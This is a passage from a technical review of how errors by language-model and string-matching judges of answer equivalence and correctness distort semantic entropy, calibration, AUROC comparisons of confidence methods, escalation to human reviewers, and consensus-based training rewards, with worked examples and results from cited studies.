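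Lamb and colleagues found in their audit that the main source of error was long-winded refusals, in which they included statements beginning "I am not sure, but...". Misjudging refusals can accidentally help. If a model refuses ten times in ten different wordings, a perfect judge puts all the refusals in one group and the entropy is 0, which normally indicates high confidence. If the judge wrongly splits them into different groups, the entropy is high, so the system flags the question as one the model can't answer reliably.

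When a model answers some of the time, the treatment of refusals can matter more than anything else. Suppose it says "Canberra" six times and refuses four times, each time in different words:

| Treatment of the four refusals | Entropy |
|---|---|
| Discard them | 0 |
| Put them in one group | 0.67 |
| Put each in its own group | 1.23 |

Discarding refusals makes the model look certain even though it declined to answer 40% of the time. Reporting the refusal rate separately would preserve that information.

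### Near-miss names and numbers

Two answers can differ by only one character and still mean different things, as with the protein variants KRAS G12C and G12D. Wrongly judging them equivalent is especially harmful because semantic entropy is meant to detect this kind of arbitrary variation.

Embeddings seem especially prone to this kind of mistake because they measure overall similarity, but language models make it too. In Han and colleagues' experiment with company records, false matches between similarly named companies became much more common as the group of records grew. The experiment did not test answers, so it does not show how often a wrong digit or a misspelt surname would lead to a false match.

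Numbers can also cause the opposite error. "1.6 km" and "1,600 metres" share little text but are the same distance. "3.14" and "3.1416" may be the same answer or different ones, depending on the precision the question requires. A useful test set would therefore include both pairs that differ by one important digit and pairs that express the same quantity in different forms. A more lenient judge would do better on the equivalent pairs but worse on the pairs that differ by a digit.

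### Order of presentation

According to Rao and Callison-Burch, earlier work has established that language-model judges comparing texts for quality can favour one position over another. They shuffled the answer options shown to their judges so that this bias would not always favour the same option. Similarly, an equivalence judge could give a different verdict when the two answers swap places.

Errors that depend on the order of the answers are easy to detect without human labels, because sameness of meaning is symmetric. If a judge matches A with B but not B with A, one of the verdicts must be wrong. The rule for combining the two verdicts then determines whether missed matches or false matches are more common. Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90 in each order, with independent errors. Requiring a match in both orders gives a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity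 of 0.99. Accepting a match in either order gives a sensitivity of almost 1 and a specificity of 0.81.

In practice, the errors in the two orders are probably correlated, so the changes would be smaller. A judge that fails to recognize "the Big Apple" as a name for New York in one order may well fail in the other too.

### A model judging its own answers

A model that judges quality may favour its own writing. It is less clear how this bias would apply to judging equivalence, since both answers in a pair come from the same model. A more likely problem seems to be that the same gaps in knowledge affect both answering and judging. A model that does not know that two chemical names refer to one compound could give each name as an answer and then judge the two answers to be different.

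In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing the judge changes which answers are labeled right. Four open models solved mathematics and science problems and judged whether their own answers were equivalent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged the same answers, and the researchers recalculated the labels. Fewer than 4% of the labels changed for any model on two sets of competition mathematics problems, compared with about 9% to 17% on science olympiad problems.

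Measured accuracy on the science problems rose for three of the four models, by up to 9 percentage points, because Claude recognised more equivalent forms. The models therefore seem to have been too strict when judging their own answers. But Claude also rejected some answers that the models had accepted. If 17% of a model's labels changed and its accuracy rose by at most 9 points, at least 4% of the labels must have gone from right to wrong.

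The test can't separate the effect of self-judging from the effect of using a weaker judge, because Claude is both a different model from the four that wrote the answers and a more capable one. Separating the two effects would require each model to judge its own answers and those of the other models. If self-judging has an effect of its own, a model should be worse at judging its own answers than its general ability as a judge would predict.

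### Short answers with little ambiguity

Many of these distortions are small when answers are short and have a clear form. In the test by Iwase and colleagues, the mathematics labels hardly depended on which judge was used. Lamb and colleagues gave the model ten example answers for each Natural Questions query to keep its output brief, which probably helped keep their error rate low.

The errors can also be nearly balanced. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, 8.6% of the science labels changed under the new judge, but accuracy moved by at most one percentage point, so roughly 4% to 5% of the labels changed in each direction. In Ye and colleagues' human check of DeepSeek's verdicts, the judge missed about 4.5% of the true matches and wrongly accepted about 3.4% of the true non-matches.

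Even when a judge's two error rates are similar, one kind of error can far outnumber the other, depending on how often the model's answers truly match. Suppose a judge has the error rates from the DeepSeek check. If 90% of answer pairs truly match, missed matches make up about 4.1% of all pairs and false matches only 0.3%, a ratio of 12 to 1. If only 10% match, false matches outnumber missed ones by about 7 to 1. Models often repeat themselves on short factual questions, so missed matches are likely to outnumber false ones there even if the judge has no particular tendency to be strict.

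### Errors that several judges share

Voting among several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this with two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which output probabilities over a fixed set of answers without writing any text. They took each model's 12 most confident errors on each of seven sets of human-rated texts, 84 per model, and checked whether three language-model judges, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, had given the same wrong verdicts.

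| Decision model | Judges' verdicts that repeated the error | Expected with independent errors | Errors that most of the three judges repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 242 of 252 (96.0%) | 50.3% | at least 79 of 84 |
| Decider | 218 of 252 (86.5%) | 47.9% | at least 67 of 84 |

The last column follows from the counts, because only ten verdicts departed from Jev's errors and outvoting an error takes two of the three judges. A majority could therefore have avoided at most five of the errors. More expensive models from the same companies did little better, repeating 94.8% of Jev's confident errors. Rao and Callison-Burch also took the median verdict of several judges, but the median never significantly beat the most accurate single judge.

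These were the most confident errors, so they probably overstate how often judges share ordinary ones. Across all of Jev's errors, judges shared them 9 to 34 percentage points more often than expected. The judges were also scoring qualities on which people disagree, such as how good an essay is. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on texts with several human raters, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed, so some of these errors may be defensible opinions that the judges share.

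Equivalence is often less subjective, but language models still shared errors on yes-or-no questions. When judging whether medical chatbot replies met a criterion, the models repeated 44.4% of the Decider's confident errors, compared with an expected 24.8%. For sampled answers, shared errors seem most likely where the standard is unclear. Several judges with the same strict prompt would all tend to separate "1998" from "1 October 1998", and a vote would also treat them as different answers.

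Suppose each of three judges is wrong on 10% of pairs. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong on 2.8%. If all three judges are wrong on the same 8% of pairs and their remaining errors are independent, the vote is wrong on 8.1%, so using three judges instead of one removes less than a fifth of the errors. The vote's error rate can't fall below the share of pairs that every judge gets wrong.

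Agreement between judges can't be used to estimate that share, because judges also agree when they make the same mistake. In Rao and Callison-Burch's study, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels on all seven sets of texts. Before paying for a panel, a researcher could estimate the share by counting how many of a few hundred human-labelled pairs all the judges get wrong.

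## Effects on calibration and on comparisons of confidence methods

In a calibration test of consistency-based confidence, the equivalence judge determines the confidence and the correctness judge determines the measured accuracy. Errors by either judge can make a well-calibrated model look miscalibrated, and errors by both can cancel out.

### Errors in the labels

Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.9 in each of a set of answers, and 90% of them are right. The correctness judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.98. It correctly accepts 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the answers and wrongly accepts another 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002, so the measured accuracy is 0.812 and the model looks overconfident by 0.088, even though its confidence matches its true accuracy.

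The same judge does less damage at lower levels of confidence:

| Confidence and true accuracy | Measured accuracy | Apparent overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.812 | 0.088 |
| 0.7 | 0.636 | 0.064 |
| 0.5 | 0.460 | 0.040 |
| 0.3 | 0.284 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 0.108 | −0.008 |

A researcher who took this pattern at face value would lower the high confidences and make a calibrated model underconfident.

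Now suppose the equivalence judge also fails to match 10% of the sampled answers with anything. A true majority share of 0.9 falls to about 0.81, almost the same as the measured accuracy of 0.812. The model looks calibrated again, but its confidence and measured accuracy are both about nine points too low.

Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, checked by hand every answer that string matching had marked wrong when DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 each answered the same 100 TriviaQA questions. String matching had rejected "Hazell" because the reference answer was "James Hazell", and another reference answer wrongly credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles instead of eight. Of the 14 DeepSeek answers marked wrong, four were right and one concerned a disputed question, which the researchers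 dropped. These corrections raised accuracy from 0.86 to 0.909 for DeepSeek and from 0.88 to 0.919 for Sonnet.

Meyer and colleagues report that the corrections also made both models look substantially better calibrated, since a confident right answer that is marked wrong looks like overconfidence. They didn't recheck the answers that the rule had accepted, so the corrected accuracies may be slightly too high.

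### Calibration relative to a grouping

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) defines calibration relative to a grouping rule, B, that puts every possible answer to a question into exactly one class. The model's confidence is the probability of its most likely class, and the model counts as right if that class contains the reference answer. A model that is calibrated relative to B is right on, for example, 70% of the questions where its confidence is 0.7.

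B could also sort answers by something other than meaning, such as their first letter, and a model could be calibrated relative to that rule too. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, for any B, a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when raising or lowering the probability of all answers in the top class, by an amount that depends on the confidence, can't reduce its loss, the quantity that training minimises. If a model were right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence was 0.7, it could reduce its loss by making the top-class answers to those questions less likely. The researchers conjecture that ordinary training on text leaves no such easy way to reduce the loss, provided the model can predict, before it starts writing, how its answers will be distributed over the classes.

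A rule for judging whether two answers match can be too coarse and still give perfect calibration. Suppose a set of questions asks for exact dates. For each question, the model gives one date with probability 0.6, another date in the same year with probability 0.3 and a date in a different year with probability 0.1. The reference answer is the first date for 60% of the questions, the second for 30% and the third for 10%. If the judge compares full dates, the confidence is 0.6 and 60% of the answers are right. If the judge compares only years, the confidence is 0.9 and it marks 90% of the answers as right. The model is calibrated under both rules, but a user who needs the exact date would see a confidence of 0.9 in answers that are right 60% of the time. A judge that matched everything would also give perfect calibration, with a confidence of 1 and every answer marked right.

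Good calibration is thus no evidence against false matches when the same rule judges both samples and references. It is better evidence against missed matches. If a judge splits the largest group of samples and the largest remaining piece still matches the reference, confidence falls while measured accuracy stays the same. The model then looks underconfident, unless the judge also rejects enough right answers to offset the drop in confidence. The theory doesn't cover a judge whose groups depend on the order of the answers, because B must assign each answer to one fixed class.

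Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 experiments on models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, with 50 samples per question. On trivia questions, the language model Qwen3-14B decided which answers were equivalent. On mathematics problems, string rules extracted and compared most of the final answers. The results depended on how the models had been trained and how they answered:

- **Base models**, trained only to predict text, were nearly all well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Even models with a billion parameters or fewer did well.
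- **Instruction-tuned models** were often miscalibrated, usually by being overconfident. Among three versions of Mistral-7B, the base model and one fine-tuned on example answers were better calibrated than one that had also undergone direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the answers people prefer.
- **Chain-of-thought answers**, in which the model writes out its reasoning first, were poorly calibrated on mathematics. Base models were underconfident because their most common answer was almost always right but often had only a weak majority. Instruction-tuned models were underconfident on grade-school problems and overconfident on competition problems.

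A judge has more chances to miss a match between full sentences than between single words. Base models were well calibrated with both kinds of answer, which suggests that missed matches were not a major problem there. The instruction-tuned models' overconfidence is also hard to explain by the labels alone, because the base models were calibrated under the same procedure.

The chain-of-thought result is less certain. If the string rules failed to extract the final answer from some responses, right answers would be split across several groups, which would also produce weak majorities. Nakkiran and colleagues instead argue that the model can't predict its answer before it has done the reasoning. For five Qwen2.5 models, they trained small add-ons to predict the distribution of the model's answers from the question alone. Calibration was worst in the settings where these predictions were worst,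 mainly chain-of-thought. This supports their explanation but doesn't rule out that extraction errors also contributed.

### Agreement against stated confidence

Matta and colleagues compared a sampling-based confidence score with two scores that need less computation, using 1,500 questions from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. The sampling-based score is the share of a question's 16 answers that the judge marks as equivalent to the given one. The other two are the probability the model states when asked how likely its answer is to be right, and the probability it assigns to "True" when asked to verify the answer. They measured calibration error as the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy across 20 bins.

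| Score | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among 16 answers | 0.251 | 0.825 |
| Stated probability | 0.778 | 0.559 |
| Probability of "True" | 0.700 | 0.596 |

Ordinary label errors can't explain such a large difference in calibration. The stated probabilities were mostly close to 1, so a calibration error of 0.778 suggests that only about a fifth of the answers were right. If the true accuracy were 0.2, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.98 would measure it as 0.196. Missed matches between samples may have helped the agreement score a little, though, because they lower confidence, which tends to improve calibration on questions the model mostly gets wrong.

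Matta and colleagues also tested whether the confidences were logically coherent, using two-part questions in which the model must find one fact and use it to find another. The model's confidence in the whole answer should not exceed its confidence in the second part when it is given the first fact. The agreement score broke this rule on 31.0% of questions, which the researchers attribute to the model.

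Sampling noise could account for much of it. If the true confidences were equal, chance alone would put the whole question ahead in up to half of the comparisons, and judge errors would add more noise. Matta and colleagues tested nine more models with the same judge and argue that this rules out judge bias. Their test shows that the results don't depend on a model judging its own answers, but any other errors by that judge would affect all the results.

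Meyer and colleagues found the opposite ranking on TriviaQA. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Sonnet, while agreement with three extra samples had 0.765 and 0.790. They measured agreement by string matching, so missed matches between equivalent answers worded differently may well explain its lower scores.

Better matching, however, could hardly have raised DeepSeek's AUROC. All three extra samples repeated the wrong answer on four of its nine errors. Even if every right answer had unanimous support, the right answers would only tie with those four errors, so the AUROC could be at most 5/9 + ½ × 4/9 ≈ 0.78. Sonnet had unanimous support on two of its eight errors, so its limit is 0.875, and missed matches could explain up to 0.085 of its shortfall. These figures are all imprecise because there are so few errors.

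### How strict labels favour low confidence

Developers often try several rules for turning a model's raw confidence into a final one and keep the rule with the lowest Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and a label of 1 (right) or 0 (wrong). Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, show how label errors affect this choice. If rules a and b give an answer confidences pₐ and p_b, and its label is ℓ, their scores on that answer differ by

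(pₐ − ℓ)² − (p_b − ℓ)² = pₐ² − p_b² − 2ℓ(pₐ − p_b)

The label appears only in the last term. If Y is the true label and s is the judge's score, averaging over n answers gives

measured difference − true difference = −(2/n) Σ (pₐ − p_b)(s − Y)

A negative difference in squared error (a minus b) favours rule a. When the judge marks a right answer wrong, s − Y = −1. If rule a gives that answer a confidence of 0.72 and rule b gives it 1.00, the difference with the true label is 0.28² − 0² ≈ 0.08, which favours b. With the judge's label, it is 0.72² − 1² ≈ −0.48, which is 0.56 lower and favours a.

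A label error doesn't affect the comparison between two confidence rules if both assign the same confidence to the answer. When a judge marks a right answer wrong, the error always favours whichever rule assigned that answer lower confidence. A strict judge therefore makes cautious rules look better than they are, and testing on more answers doesn't fix this if the judge keeps making the same kind of error.

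Feng and colleagues tested this on questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3-8B answered each question and stated a confidence. The researchers then fitted two standard kinds of correction, Platt and isotonic maps, which convert a model's confidence into a new value that fits the labels better. They used exact-match labels both to fit the maps and to choose the best rule for each combination of model and question set. On 141 new answers, they compared the chosen rules with the model's raw stated confidence:

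| Experiment | Exact-match labels | Human labels | 95% interval for human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 141 answers | −0.239 | +0.103 | 0.033 to 0.166 |
| Second, 144 answers | −0.121 | +0.017 | −0.031 to 0.060 |

Negative values favour the chosen rules. In the first experiment, the chosen rules scored 0.239 better than raw confidence under exact match but 0.103 worse under human labels. Exact match rejected 48 of the 115 right answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones, so all its errors lowered the measured accuracy, which came out at 48% instead of the true 82%. The identity also implies that the chosen rules were on average about 0.50 less confident than the raw scores on the 48 right answers that exact match rejected.

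In two of the six combinations, the confidence selected using the exact-match labels was constant, so it couldn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Each selection was based on only about 16 questions, so some of the harm may have come from chance.

The second experiment used 255 new questions and chose one rule for all combinations. The human labels again favoured raw confidence, but the 95% interval for the difference includes zero. The interval excludes zero only when the 32 responses in which the model declined to answer count as failures, which raises the difference to 0.051. The evidence for an actual reversal therefore comes mainly from the first experiment, although exact match shifted the comparison toward less confident rules in both.

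### Strict and lenient graders

Feng and colleagues also measured how strict and lenient nine graders were on answers that older systems, such as GPT-4, had written to trivia questions. People checked the facts behind 400 answers and found 272 right and 112 wrong. Strict error is the average credit lost on right answers, and lenient error is the average credit given to wrong ones. For a yes-or-no grader, these are 1 − Se and 1 − Sp. The last two columns apply the error rates to two hypothetical models:

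| Grader | Strict error | Lenient error | Measured accuracy if 90% are right | Measured accuracy if 30% are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.821 | 0.010 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Word overlap (token F1) | 0.666 | 0.069 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| Reference appears in answer | 0.284 | 0.058 | 0.65 | 0.26 |
| BEM, a trained equivalence model | 0.153 | 0.395 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| PEDANTS, a trained classifier | 0.164 | 0.318 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
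| Language model, five-point scale | 0.161 | 0.071 | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| Language model, 0 to 1 score | 0.169 | 0.062 | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| Language model, right or wrong | 0.198 | 0.027 | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| FactForm | 0.082 | 0.073 | 0.83 | 0.33 |

BEM estimates the strong model's accuracy fairly closely but overestimates the weak model's, putting it above 50%. The three ordinary language-model judges give nearly accurate estimates for the weak model but underestimate the strong one by 14 to 18 points. Exact match rejected far more correct answers here than in the first experiment, presumably because Feng and colleagues had asked their own models for concise answers.

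Feng and colleagues' FactForm also gives the language model a short note from Wikipedia, which helps because reference lists are incomplete. About 30% of the sampled answers that the dataset marked incorrect were factually right. A judge can correctly find that such an answer differs in meaning from every reference and still mislabel it. On answers that the dataset marked correct, though, the plain right-or-wrong judge was more accurate than FactForm.

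Average error rates don't determine whether a judge will pick the wrong rule. In earlier tests, the five-point judge picked the wrong rule for one set of answers on every run. When the researchers randomly reassigned its errors among answers with the same model, question set and true label, the wrong choice remained in only 8.2% of cases.

So far, better grading has helped only modestly in choosing rules. On the data that Feng and colleagues used to develop FactForm, grading with FactForm led to the same choice of rule as human labels. On 998 new answers, FactForm and most of the other graders led to the same choice, a rule that was worse than the best one by a negligible 0.002. Exact match and word overlap led to the choice of a constant, which was worse than the best rule by 0.042.

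### Errors shared by the score and the label

AUROC ignores the size of the confidences, but it still depends on the labels. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, work out what happens when label errors are unrelated to the confidence score. Let a be the share of answers labelled right that really are right, and b the share labelled wrong that really are wrong. Their formula simplifies to

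measured AUROC − 0.5 = (a + b − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

With a true accuracy of 0.9 and the judge from the start of this section, a is 0.998 but b is 0.52. Out of 1,000 answers, the judge marks 98 wrong answers and 90 right ones as wrong. A true AUROC of 0.80 would therefore be measured as about 0.66. As the model's accuracy rises, mislabelled right answers make up a larger share of the answers marked wrong.

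Every method's AUROC shrinks toward 0.5 by the same factor, so the methods' ranking stays the same on average. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler formula for labels that flip at random with probability p: measured AUROC = (1 − 2p) × true AUROC + p. The two formulas agree when right and wrong answers are equally common.

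The ranking of confidence methods can change if the same feature influences both the confidence score and the label errors. Santilli and colleagues call this mutual bias, and their main example is answer length. Suppose half of a model's answers are short and half are long, and 80% of each are right. A score that depends only on length and is higher for short answers has a true AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance. But if the correctness judge marks 95% of the right short answers as correct and only 60% of the right long ones, the measured AUROC is 0.65, even if the judge never marks a wrong answer as correct.

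Santilli and colleagues found this pattern when they tested eight confidence methods on four models and four question sets, using seven kinds of correctness measure. The probability of the whole answer had a rank correlation of −0.9 with its length, since each additional word makes the exact wording less likely. Correctness labels based on ROUGE-L overlap had correlations of −0.5 to −0.7 with length, depending on the threshold, while labels from a language-model judge had a correlation of about zero. Using the number of words or characters in an answer as a confidence score was competitive with real confidence methods under the overlap labels but came last under the language-model judge. The two versions of semantic entropy were much less correlated with length, at −0.3 and 0.1.

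Four people also labelled each of 450 answers. The language-model judge agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another (kappas of 0.80 to 0.85 for the judge and 0.83 to 0.86 among the people). ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.5, which several earlier studies had used, had a kappa of zero. But the labellers were instructed to compare each answer with the reference and ignore their own knowledge. The high agreement shows that the judge was good at matching answers to references, but it doesn't measure the effect of the incomplete references that Feng and colleagues found.

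Mutual bias can arise more directly in consistency-based confidence when the same model judges both equivalence and correctness. The model may wrongly judge that an unusually worded correct answer differs in meaning from both the other samples and the reference answer. The answer then gets low confidence and is marked wrong, so the confidence method appears to have detected an error. Santilli and colleagues warn about this case but expect the effect to be limited because language-model judges make relatively few errors.

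Researchers can report selectively by choosing the correctness measure that favours a particular confidence score. Ielanskyi and colleagues ranked 14 scores using the average over several language-model judges, then looked for the correctness measure that most favoured each score. Perplexity, which is based on the average probability of the words in an answer, was in the top three in 12.5% of comparisons with the averaged judges and 44.4% with its most favourable measure. One version of semantic entropy rose from 12.5% to 33.3%, and answer length from 31.2% to 56.2%.

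One recommendation is to calculate the AUROC separately with each of several judges and average the results. With a single judge, the standard deviation of a method's estimated performance could reach 0.04, and averaging over four judges roughly halved it. Feng and colleagues object that averaging can't remove errors that all the judges share, such as rejecting correct answers that are missing from the reference answers.

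### Changing the equivalence judge

The equivalence judge can also change which method looks best. Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, calculated semantic entropy from 16 answers by Google's Gemma-2-9B, grouping them either with an entailment model or by the similarity of their embeddings. These are the expected calibration errors of the confidences that go with each grouping, compared with the model's probability for the first word or symbol of its answer:

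| Questions | First-token probability | Entailment groups | Embedding groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.156 | 0.129 | 0.198 |
| TriviaQA with passage | 0.241 | 0.240 | 0.287 |
| TriviaQA without passage | 0.160 | 0.144 | 0.180 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.067 | 0.138 | 0.070 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.095 | 0.130 | 0.107 |

On CoQA and on TriviaQA without the passage, the sampling method is better calibrated than the first-token probability when answers are grouped by entailment, but worse when they are grouped by embeddings. Researchers who tested only one of these judges could therefore have found either method better calibrated, depending on which judge they chose.

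Neither method of judging equivalence was better on every dataset. Grouping answers by entailment gave a higher AUROC than grouping them by embedding similarity on CoQA (0.709 against 0.646), but a much lower one on OpenBookQA (0.535 against 0.668). OpenBookQA and ARC-Challenge are multiple-choice tests, and an entailment model may have too little text to compare when the answer is a single letter. The researchers also used the similarity threshold that favoured the embedding method.

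Label errors can make an equivalence judge look worse than it is. Manchingal and colleagues checked groups of answers that fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B had judged equivalent. On 38% of questions, at least one group contained both an answer that matched the reference and one that did not, which looks like a false match. The researchers read a random sample of 40 such cases. In 31, string comparison with the reference had marked a correct answer wrong, such as "Five" when the reference was "5". Only seven were false matches, such as "a friend of his" grouped with "a man named Stephens", and two were too long to classify. The models had therefore wrongly merged answers on roughly 7% to 9% of questions, about a fifth of the apparent rate.

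## Effects on abstention, escalation and consensus rewards

When confidence is low, a system can abstain (decline to answer) or escalate the question to a person or a stronger model. Missed matches cause unnecessary abstentions and escalations, and false matches hide disagreement that a person should have seen.

### A thousand questions

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions five times each. The five answers all mean the same thing on 800 questions and differ in meaning on the other 200. An equivalence judge compares the first answer with each of the other four, and the system escalates the question unless the judge marks all four as matching.

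With a sensitivity of 0.95 and independent errors, the judge recognises all four matches on 0.95⁴ ≈ 81% of the stable questions. The system needlessly escalates the rest, about 148 questions.

Now suppose each unstable question has one odd answer, which is not the first. The system accepts such a question only if the judge falsely matches the odd answer and also recognises the three true matches. With a specificity of 0.98, this has probability 0.02 × 0.95³ ≈ 0.017, so the system accepts about 3 of the 200. But judges can be much worse at telling apart near misses, such as two similar names or doses. If the false-match rate on such answers is 0.30, the system accepts about 51.

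Both results are compatible with the same audit. Suppose 5% of the truly different pairs in the audit are near misses, and the judge wrongly matches 30% of these but only 0.5% of the others. The average false-match rate is 0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.005 ≈ 0.02, so the audit gives a specificity of 0.98. An overseer relying on that figure would expect to miss about three unstable questions, but would miss closer to 51 if the disagreements in actual use are mostly near misses.

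An average sensitivity can be similarly misleading. If all the missed matches come from oddly worded first answers that match none of the other four, the sensitivity is still 0.95, but the system needlessly escalates only 40 stable questions instead of 148.

A more tolerant rule reduces false alarms but misses most unstable questions. If the system escalates only when at least two of the four comparisons fail, false alarms fall from 148 to 11, but with a specificity of 0.98 it now accepts 172 of the 200 unstable questions. A missed match and an odd answer each produce one failed comparison, so a rule that tolerates one failure allows both. Under the original rule, taking more samples makes false alarms more common. With ten answers per question, all nine comparisons have to succeed, and the system needlessly escalates 296 stable questions.

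### Changing the judge

A threshold that works with one judge can fail with another. This table applies the original rule to the same 1,000 questions, using the strict and lenient judges from earlier sections:

| Judge | Stable questions escalated | Unstable questions accepted | Total escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Se 0.95, Sp 0.98 | 148 | 3 | 345 |
| Same, but 0.30 false matches on near misses | 148 | 51 | 297 |
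| Strict: Se 0.80, Sp 0.98 | 472 | 2 | 670 |
| Lenient: Se 0.98, Sp 0.80 | 62 | 38 | 224 |

Replacing the lenient judge with the strict one triples the reviewers' workload, although the model's answers haven't changed. The same thing could happen by accident if a provider updates the language model that acts as the judge.

An operator could keep the workload constant by always escalating the 20% of questions with the highest entropy. But the judge would still affect which questions those were, and a strict judge would include some whose answers varied only in wording. It is safer to use questions with known answers to choose the threshold again whenever the judge changes.

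### Tests in medicine

Farquhar and colleagues evaluated abstention with what they call rejection accuracy, the share of remaining questions the system answers correctly after refusing those with the highest entropy. A false alarm has little effect on this measure if plenty of other questions remain, but the user who asked the refused question gets no answer.

In *Reducing Large Language Model Safety Risks in Women's Health using Semantic Entropy*, Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) tested semantic entropy on questions from the UK membership examination for obstetricians and gynaecologists. GPT-4o answered 1,670 questions ten times each. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.76 for detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.62 for perplexity, which ignores meaning.

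The ranking was useful even though the grouping of answers by meaning succeeded on only 30% of the questions. A fixed threshold might be less robust. If most of the grouping failures were splits, they would raise the entropy of many stable questions, and a threshold chosen with a better judge would flag too many of them.

Specialists also checked the answers to 105 questions by hand. Semantic entropy scored 0.97 on these questions, and perplexity scored 0.57. Better correctness labels may explain part of semantic entropy's improvement, but they should have helped perplexity too, so the 105 questions may have differed from the rest in other ways.

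Multiple-choice questions avoid most equivalence errors, because a program only has to compare letters. *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues, 2026) used such questions to study what happens when models confer. Three copies of a model, each with a different specialist role, answered a medical question separately. They then read a summary of all three analyses and voted again.

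The copies agreed more often after conferring, but their agreement was less informative. Its AUROC for detecting wrong answers fell from 0.62–0.69 to 0.54–0.57, depending on the model and question set. On US licensing questions where the final vote was unanimous, 81% to 94% of the answers were right if the first vote had also been unanimous, but 58% to 63% were right if it had split two to one. Conferring had much the same effect as false matches, since it removed disagreement before the system could measure it.

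When Qwen3-32B answered the 80% of US questions with the most agreement and deferred the rest, 10.2% of its answers were wrong if the system used the votes cast before the models conferred, and 15.5% if it used the final votes. Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues recommend using the earlier votes to decide when to defer.

Their program still had to extract a letter from each response, and it counted a missing letter as a dissenting vote. This has the same effect as failing to recognize that two answers match, but it can't have caused many false alarms, because letters were missing from fewer than 0.4% of the first analyses and 1.9% of the revised ones.

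### What the overseer sees

False alarms also delay other questions when escalated questions wait in a queue for a human expert, as in the system that *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) models. In the first row of the table above, 148 of the 345 escalated questions, or 43%, are false alarms.

The same study points out that the system gets no correct label for the answers it accepts, so one kind of judge error is easier to notice than the other. A reviewer who receives five versions of the same answer can see that the judge wrongly treated them as different, but nobody reviews a question on which a false match hid the disagreement. An operator who adjusted the judge in response to reviewers' complaints would therefore tend to make it more lenient, which would reduce complaints but hide more disagreements.

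Sending reviewers a few randomly chosen accepted questions would help. A random sample of 100 would contain about seven unstable questions if 51 of the 703 accepted were unstable, but probably none if only 3 of 655 were.

Escalation also helps less if the expert makes mistakes. *Fail Fast, or Ask* (2025) warns of an "accuracy drag", in which people are more likely to be wrong on questions that are difficult for the model. Detecting all 200 unstable questions would then not guarantee 200 right answers.

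### The majority as a training label

Agreement can also serve as a reward for training the model. The method in *TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, does this for questions without reference answers:

1. The model answers each question many times.
2. A program extracts the final answers and groups those that match.
3. The largest group becomes the label, as if it were the reference answer.
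4. Each answer in that group earns a reward of 1, and every other answer earns 0.
5. An update makes the rewarded answers more likely.

The equivalence judge here is usually a rule for comparing mathematical answers. For example, *CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) uses symbolic equivalence instead of string comparison, which should allow 1/2 to match 0.5. Errors in any such rule now affect what the model learns.

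Suppose a model answers a question 20 times. Nine answers are right, six share the same wrong value, and five are wrong in different ways.

| What the judge does | Rewarded answers | Wrong answers rewarded | Right answers unrewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 9 right | 0 | 0 |
| Splits the right answers 7 and 2 | 7 right | 0 | 2 |
| Splits the right answers 5 and 4 | 6 wrong | 6 | 9 |
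| Merges the right answers with the shared wrong one | 9 right, 6 wrong | 6 | 0 |

In the second row, the label is still right, and training mainly teaches the model to prefer the more common way of writing the answer. In the third row, a missed match changes the label, so training makes the right answer less likely, even though the model was already giving it more often than any other.

A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), makes weak majorities especially influential. It subtracts the average reward for the question from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. In the third row, the six rewarded answers each get a value of +1.53, and the other 14 each get −0.65. If all 20 answers had the same reward, these values would be zero.

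*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) therefore gives positive rewards only when one answer is common enough and clearly ahead of the next. That would probably prevent the mistake in the third row, where the groups have six and five answers. It would do little to prevent the mistake in the fourth row, because merging makes the majority look stronger.

### Wrong majorities and wrong matches

A majority can be wrong even if the judge makes no mistakes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two causes. The model may favour a wrong answer in the long run, or it may favour the right one but produce a wrong majority by chance in a particular sample. For a question with two possible answers, let ρ be the probability that the model gives the right one and m the number of samples. They show that

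probability that the sampled majority differs from the long-run favourite ≤ exp[−2m(ρ − ½)²]

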